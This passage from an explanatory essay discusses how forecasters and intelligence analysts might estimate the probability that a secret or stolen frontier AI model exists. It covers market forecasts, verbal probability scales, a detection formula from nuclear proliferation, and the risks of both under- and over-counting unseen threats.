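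None of these questions is about whether a secret project has built a leading model. The closest forecasts are about well-known companies. In 2025 Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, gave Meta an 8% chance of having the most capable internal system at the end of that year, with individual estimates from 5% to 18%. The forecasters gave these estimates even though the public might never learn whether Meta was first.

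Manifold traders also thought it 73% likely in May 2026 that a training run in China would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP before 2027 (Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*). That threshold is a fifth of the estimated training compute for xAI's Grok 4. A large Chinese training run is therefore quite likely, but this doesn't mean that a secret or top-three one is likely.

### How analysts express uncertainty

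Intelligence analysts often use words where forecasters use percentages. American intelligence standards assign these words ranges, such as 55 to 80% for "likely", 5 to 20% for "very unlikely" and 1 to 5% for "almost no chance". Analysts rate their confidence separately, because a 10% estimate based on good sources deserves more trust than a 10% guess.

The security company Recorded Future used similar language in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), judging that Chinese models were "likely" three to six months behind American ones and that China was "unlikely" to take a lasting lead by 2030. Such words are easy to read but hard to combine. On the American scale, the central estimates for claims A and B are "almost no chance" and "very unlikely" respectively. A policymaker might treat both as negligible, yet an 8% chance that a hostile state has a copy of a leading model could justify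 a lot of spending on security.

Nuclear analysts have long tried to estimate how many secret programmes they are missing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) combines the rate at which states start secret programmes with the chance D that inspectors detect them. If both stay constant over T years, its formula becomes

R = rate × T × (1 − D)

With one attempt every 20 years, a four-year period and a 90% chance of detection, R is 0.05 × 4 × 0.1 = 2%. If the chance of detection is only 50%, R is 10%. R is the expected number of undetected programmes, which can exceed one, although the paper calls it a probability. The two are nearly equal when R is small. The 90% is the International Atomic Energy Agency's target for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. AI has no such inspectors, so it would be safer to assume a lower chance of detection.

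### Two opposite mistakes

People can get the answer badly wrong by assuming that what they haven't seen doesn't exist. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, argues that organisations systematically underestimate how many spies they have, because the best ones never get caught. An AI company would make this mistake if it counted only the disloyal employees it had found, as would someone who set the probability of claim B to zero because no developer has announced a theft.

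The opposite mistake is to treat everything possible as probable. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret underwater data centre could carry out a training run with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. But large runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult under the sea. A government would also have to obtain the pressure vessels and lay power cables without anyone noticing. Intelligence agencies should give the possibility some attention, but it adds almost nothing to the estimated probability of claim A.

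Long lists of routes encourage this second mistake. If someone thinks of 20 far-fetched routes and gives each 1% to be cautious, they add up to

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

That is more than twice the central estimate for claim B, and it comes entirely from refusing to give any route a probability below 1%. It is better to give the unlikely routes one combined probability. Famous cases of secret codebreaking can mislead in a similar way, because they leave out the times when no secret group was ahead.

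### The argument against giving a number

Some people would reject any attempt to estimate this probability from public evidence. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* comes close to this view. It argues that the American and Chinese governments and their companies have little reason to reveal their progress or their problems, so outsiders see the real state of the competition only when an event exposes it. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, whose release in January 2025 showed that the gap between American and Chinese models was much smaller than people had believed.

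The strongest argument against giving a probability is that it would look more reliable than it is. Weather forecasters can correct their methods because they find out every day whether they were right, but someone who estimates an 8% chance of a secret theft may never find out. There is no large set of similar cases to learn from, and the most important inputs are guesses that reasonable people could set ten times higher or lower. Combining those guesses arithmetically makes the result look like a measurement. Once a newspaper prints "8%", readers will forget the range around it.

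This is a strong objection to quoting 8%, or the combined 10%, without the range. It is a weaker objection to the procedure, because governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on security even without an estimate. A company that spends nothing on catching spies is acting as if the risk were tiny, and writing down the inputs lets other people see and challenge that assumption.

Some conclusions also hold when the guesses change a lot. Claim D with a 12-month lag is almost certain under any reasonable guesses, because anyone can download a model that good. Claim B stays more likely than claim A unless one is very optimistic about the companies' security or very pessimistic about secret projects.

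Forecasters can also test themselves on related questions whose answers will become public. In 2026 Sentinel gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. One of its forecasters later named a shortage of chips as the main thing that could prevent this. A forecaster who does well on many such questions deserves somewhat more trust on questions that nobody can check.
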